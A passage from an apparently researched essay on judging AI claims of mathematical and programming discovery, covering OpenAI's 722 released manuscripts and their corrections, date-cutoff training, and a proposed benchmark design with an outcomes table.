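The design has weaknesses. It relies on Bloom to know which problems are open, and he had been wrong about that before. The risk is smaller here because most of the 68 problems have received a lot of attention in recent decades. A model could also find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines. Passing the test also doesn't show that a proof contains a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts can take a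 long time to tell whether this is the case.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, also rules out memorised answers by using problems that its contributors have solved but whose proofs they have never published. Some of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In the second round, expert referees graded proofs from four AI systems without knowing which system had written which proof. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's proof passed. The test is fair to the models because each problem is known to be solvable, but a model that passes has only matched what a person has already done.

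### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. OpenAI described them as "raw research data". *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the results and special cases for another 27 percent.

OpenAI said it gave the model about 4,000 problems. If the model fully solved 63 percent of 372, that is about 234, or 6 percent of the problems it tried. This isn't a success rate like Epoch AI's, because the model may have solved problems that OpenAI didn't report. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. OpenAI also hasn't listed the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't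 judge how hard the full set was.

It is also unclear who chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because they are so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. If so, it may have picked questions it could answer. But posing good questions is also a skill, and tests like Epoch AI's don't measure it.

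There is less doubt about how much searching the model did. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that almost every result came from one instruction to one agent, though some took several attempts. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot subscription. If both are true, the model was choosing its approaches fairly well. But Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the results, so nobody can check whether the other prompts contained hints.

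In its first corrections, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. One wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists faults in their proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

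Software has checked the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, or 42 percent, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Infobae gave the same percentage at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable. He worries mainly about the unchecked majority and thinks some of them will contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

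Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements, even for the checked results, matched the original problems. They saw little room for error in one of the most important results, which narrows down where a function closely connected to the prime numbers can equal zero. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

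OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, has a written version and a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the two and found that they don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. If he is right, the result holds, but anyone who used the written paper to search for prior art would be checking the wrong argument.

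The proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, is still a long way from full verification. In late November the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, although the result had already simplified his own work. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his comments from the *Financial Times*, adds that the proof had not been checked. By contrast, outside mathematicians had already worked through OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication.

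The release therefore contains some results that are correct and better than any on record, and many whose status is unknown. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds or how much of each proof is new.

### Models trained only on text from before a certain date

A date cutoff is another way to rule out retrieval. Researchers train a model only on text from before a certain year, then give it a problem that people solved later. If the model finds the solution, the solution can't have come from its training text. The University of Zurich models that Felin cites would suit such a test.

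For programming, the training cutoff could be 1968, a year before Strassen's method, and the task could be to find a way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices with fewer than eight multiplications. The answer is easy to check, and people have known it for so long that no one disputes its importance.

The main difficulty is that people had written very little about programming by 1968. A model trained on that text would probably fail because it could hardly program at all, so its failure wouldn't show whether past human work sets a ceiling on what a model can do. Researchers could describe a simple programming language in the prompt, with a few examples, and see whether the model could write programs of a different kind from the examples. This would test whether the model can learn something absent from its training text, but not whether it can beat experts, since any beginner could do the same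 tasks.

Later text can also leak into the training data. An old book may carry a modern introduction, and a scanned newspaper may have the wrong date in its record. If a collection has a billion documents and one in 100,000 has the wrong date, it could contain 10,000 documents from after the cutoff. Researchers can check for leaks by asking the model about later events, but a model that can't answer questions about the moon landing may still have been trained on a leaked page about matrices. Training on example answers can also add modern knowledge if a recent model or a living person wrote them.

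The wording of a test question may reveal part of the discovery. Before Strassen, people had little reason to suspect that two 2×2 matrices could be multiplied with fewer than eight multiplications, so asking for a method that uses fewer already hints that one exists. A better prompt would ask for either such a method or a proof that none exists, much as Epoch AI's test accepts both proofs and disproofs.

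For most purposes, researchers can get a cutoff more simply by giving a finished model problems that were still open when its training data ended. FrontierMath Erdős does this, so no one has to train a weaker model on old books. The problems become less useful as solutions are published, but Epoch AI can remove solved ones before testing newer models.

### A test for hard programming problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of open mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. It is a useful starting point for a programming test, but the checkers take a lot of work to get right. Epoch AI withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their checkers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four tries per problem, and a solution counts towards the main results only after a mathematician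 has confirmed it.

A test of the ceiling claim could use 50 programming problems like those on which systems have already claimed records, such as SAT solvers and kernels for graphics chips. It would work like this:

1. **Freeze the human record.** Specialists find the best known solution to each problem. The organisers publish it and offer a prize to anyone who can supply a better one within three months. They then fix the record and test only models whose training data ended before that date.
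2. **Build a checker and attack it.** The checker runs on a separate machine and uses inputs that no contestant has seen. Before the test, the organisers pay programmers to try to cheat it. They also time the record program repeatedly, so that they know how large a lead has to be before it means anything.
3. **Fix the budget and publish every failure.** Each system gets the same amount of money, time and attempts for each problem, with no human help. The organisers report all 50 outcomes.
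4. **Give human specialists the same chance.** For each problem, a team that has not seen the system's solution gets the same checker, computing time and budget, but no language model.
5. **Search for prior art.** Other specialists look for each new solution and its main ideas in earlier papers and code. They examine the machine's and the human team's solutions together, without knowing which is which.
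6. **Repeat the test with a weaker model.** The rest of the system stays the same, including the number of attempts. The organisers also run a version that makes random changes to programs, as the FunSearch researchers did.

The prize in step 1 should bring out unrecorded work, such as the fast C++ routine that Neri thought someone had probably written before AlphaDev. Publishing the failures matters because false records are likely. If measurement error gives a system a 2 percent chance of appearing to beat each record, the chance of at least one false record in 50 problems is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent.

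Some records are old only because nobody has tried to beat them, so the test needs human teams for comparison. If the system beats 12 records and the teams beat 10 of the same 12, most of those records were weak. The budget must be large enough for a fair comparison. At $100 an hour, Epoch AI's $300 would buy only three hours of a specialist's time, while $10,000 would buy 100 hours.

Before the search for prior art, the organisers could decide that a named technique, such as simulated annealing, counts as a part and a single instruction does not. The searchers should use language models as well as their own knowledge, since GPT-5 found papers that Bloom had missed. Having the new solution also helps them, because an old method is easier to find when they know what it looks like.

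Comparing the strong model with the weaker one helps to separate the effect of judgement from the effect of search. Suppose the strong model's proposals beat the record one time in 100, and the weaker model's one time in 10,000. With 1,000 independent attempts at each problem, the strong model would almost certainly beat the record, while the weaker one would have about a 10 percent chance. Over 50 problems, the strong model would be expected to beat the record on essentially all of them, and the weaker one on about five. If the two models scored about the same, the search would account for most of the success.

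A weaker model may also lose because it writes worse code. To control for this, each model could describe its ideas in words, and a third model could write all the programs. The models and the specialists could also rank a list of possible approaches before anyone runs them, which would test intuition without any search.

The table matches possible outcomes to the three parts of the claim. More than one row can apply, because some rows describe records and others compare models. "Known parts" means techniques the searchers found in earlier work.

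| Outcome | Models can't beat the best human solution | Models only join known parts | Models lack intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the system nor the human teams beat any records | Untouched, since the records may be the best possible | Untouched | Untouched |
| The human teams beat several records and the system beats none | Supported | Untouched | Untouched, since the system may have failed for other reasons |
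| The system beats a record, but its solution turns out to be in earlier work | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| The system beats a record using known parts, and so does the human team | Refuted, but only for a weak record | Supported | Untouched |
| The system beats a record using known parts, and the human team doesn't | Refuted | Supported | Untouched |
| The system beats a record with a main idea that nobody can find in earlier work | Refuted | Refuted | Untouched |
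| The weaker model or random changes beat just as many records | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched, since search may explain the success |
| The strong model beats far more records than the weaker one, with a third model writing all the code | Untouched | Untouched | Refuted |
| The strong model ranks untried approaches no better than chance, and specialists do better | Untouched | Untouched | Supported |
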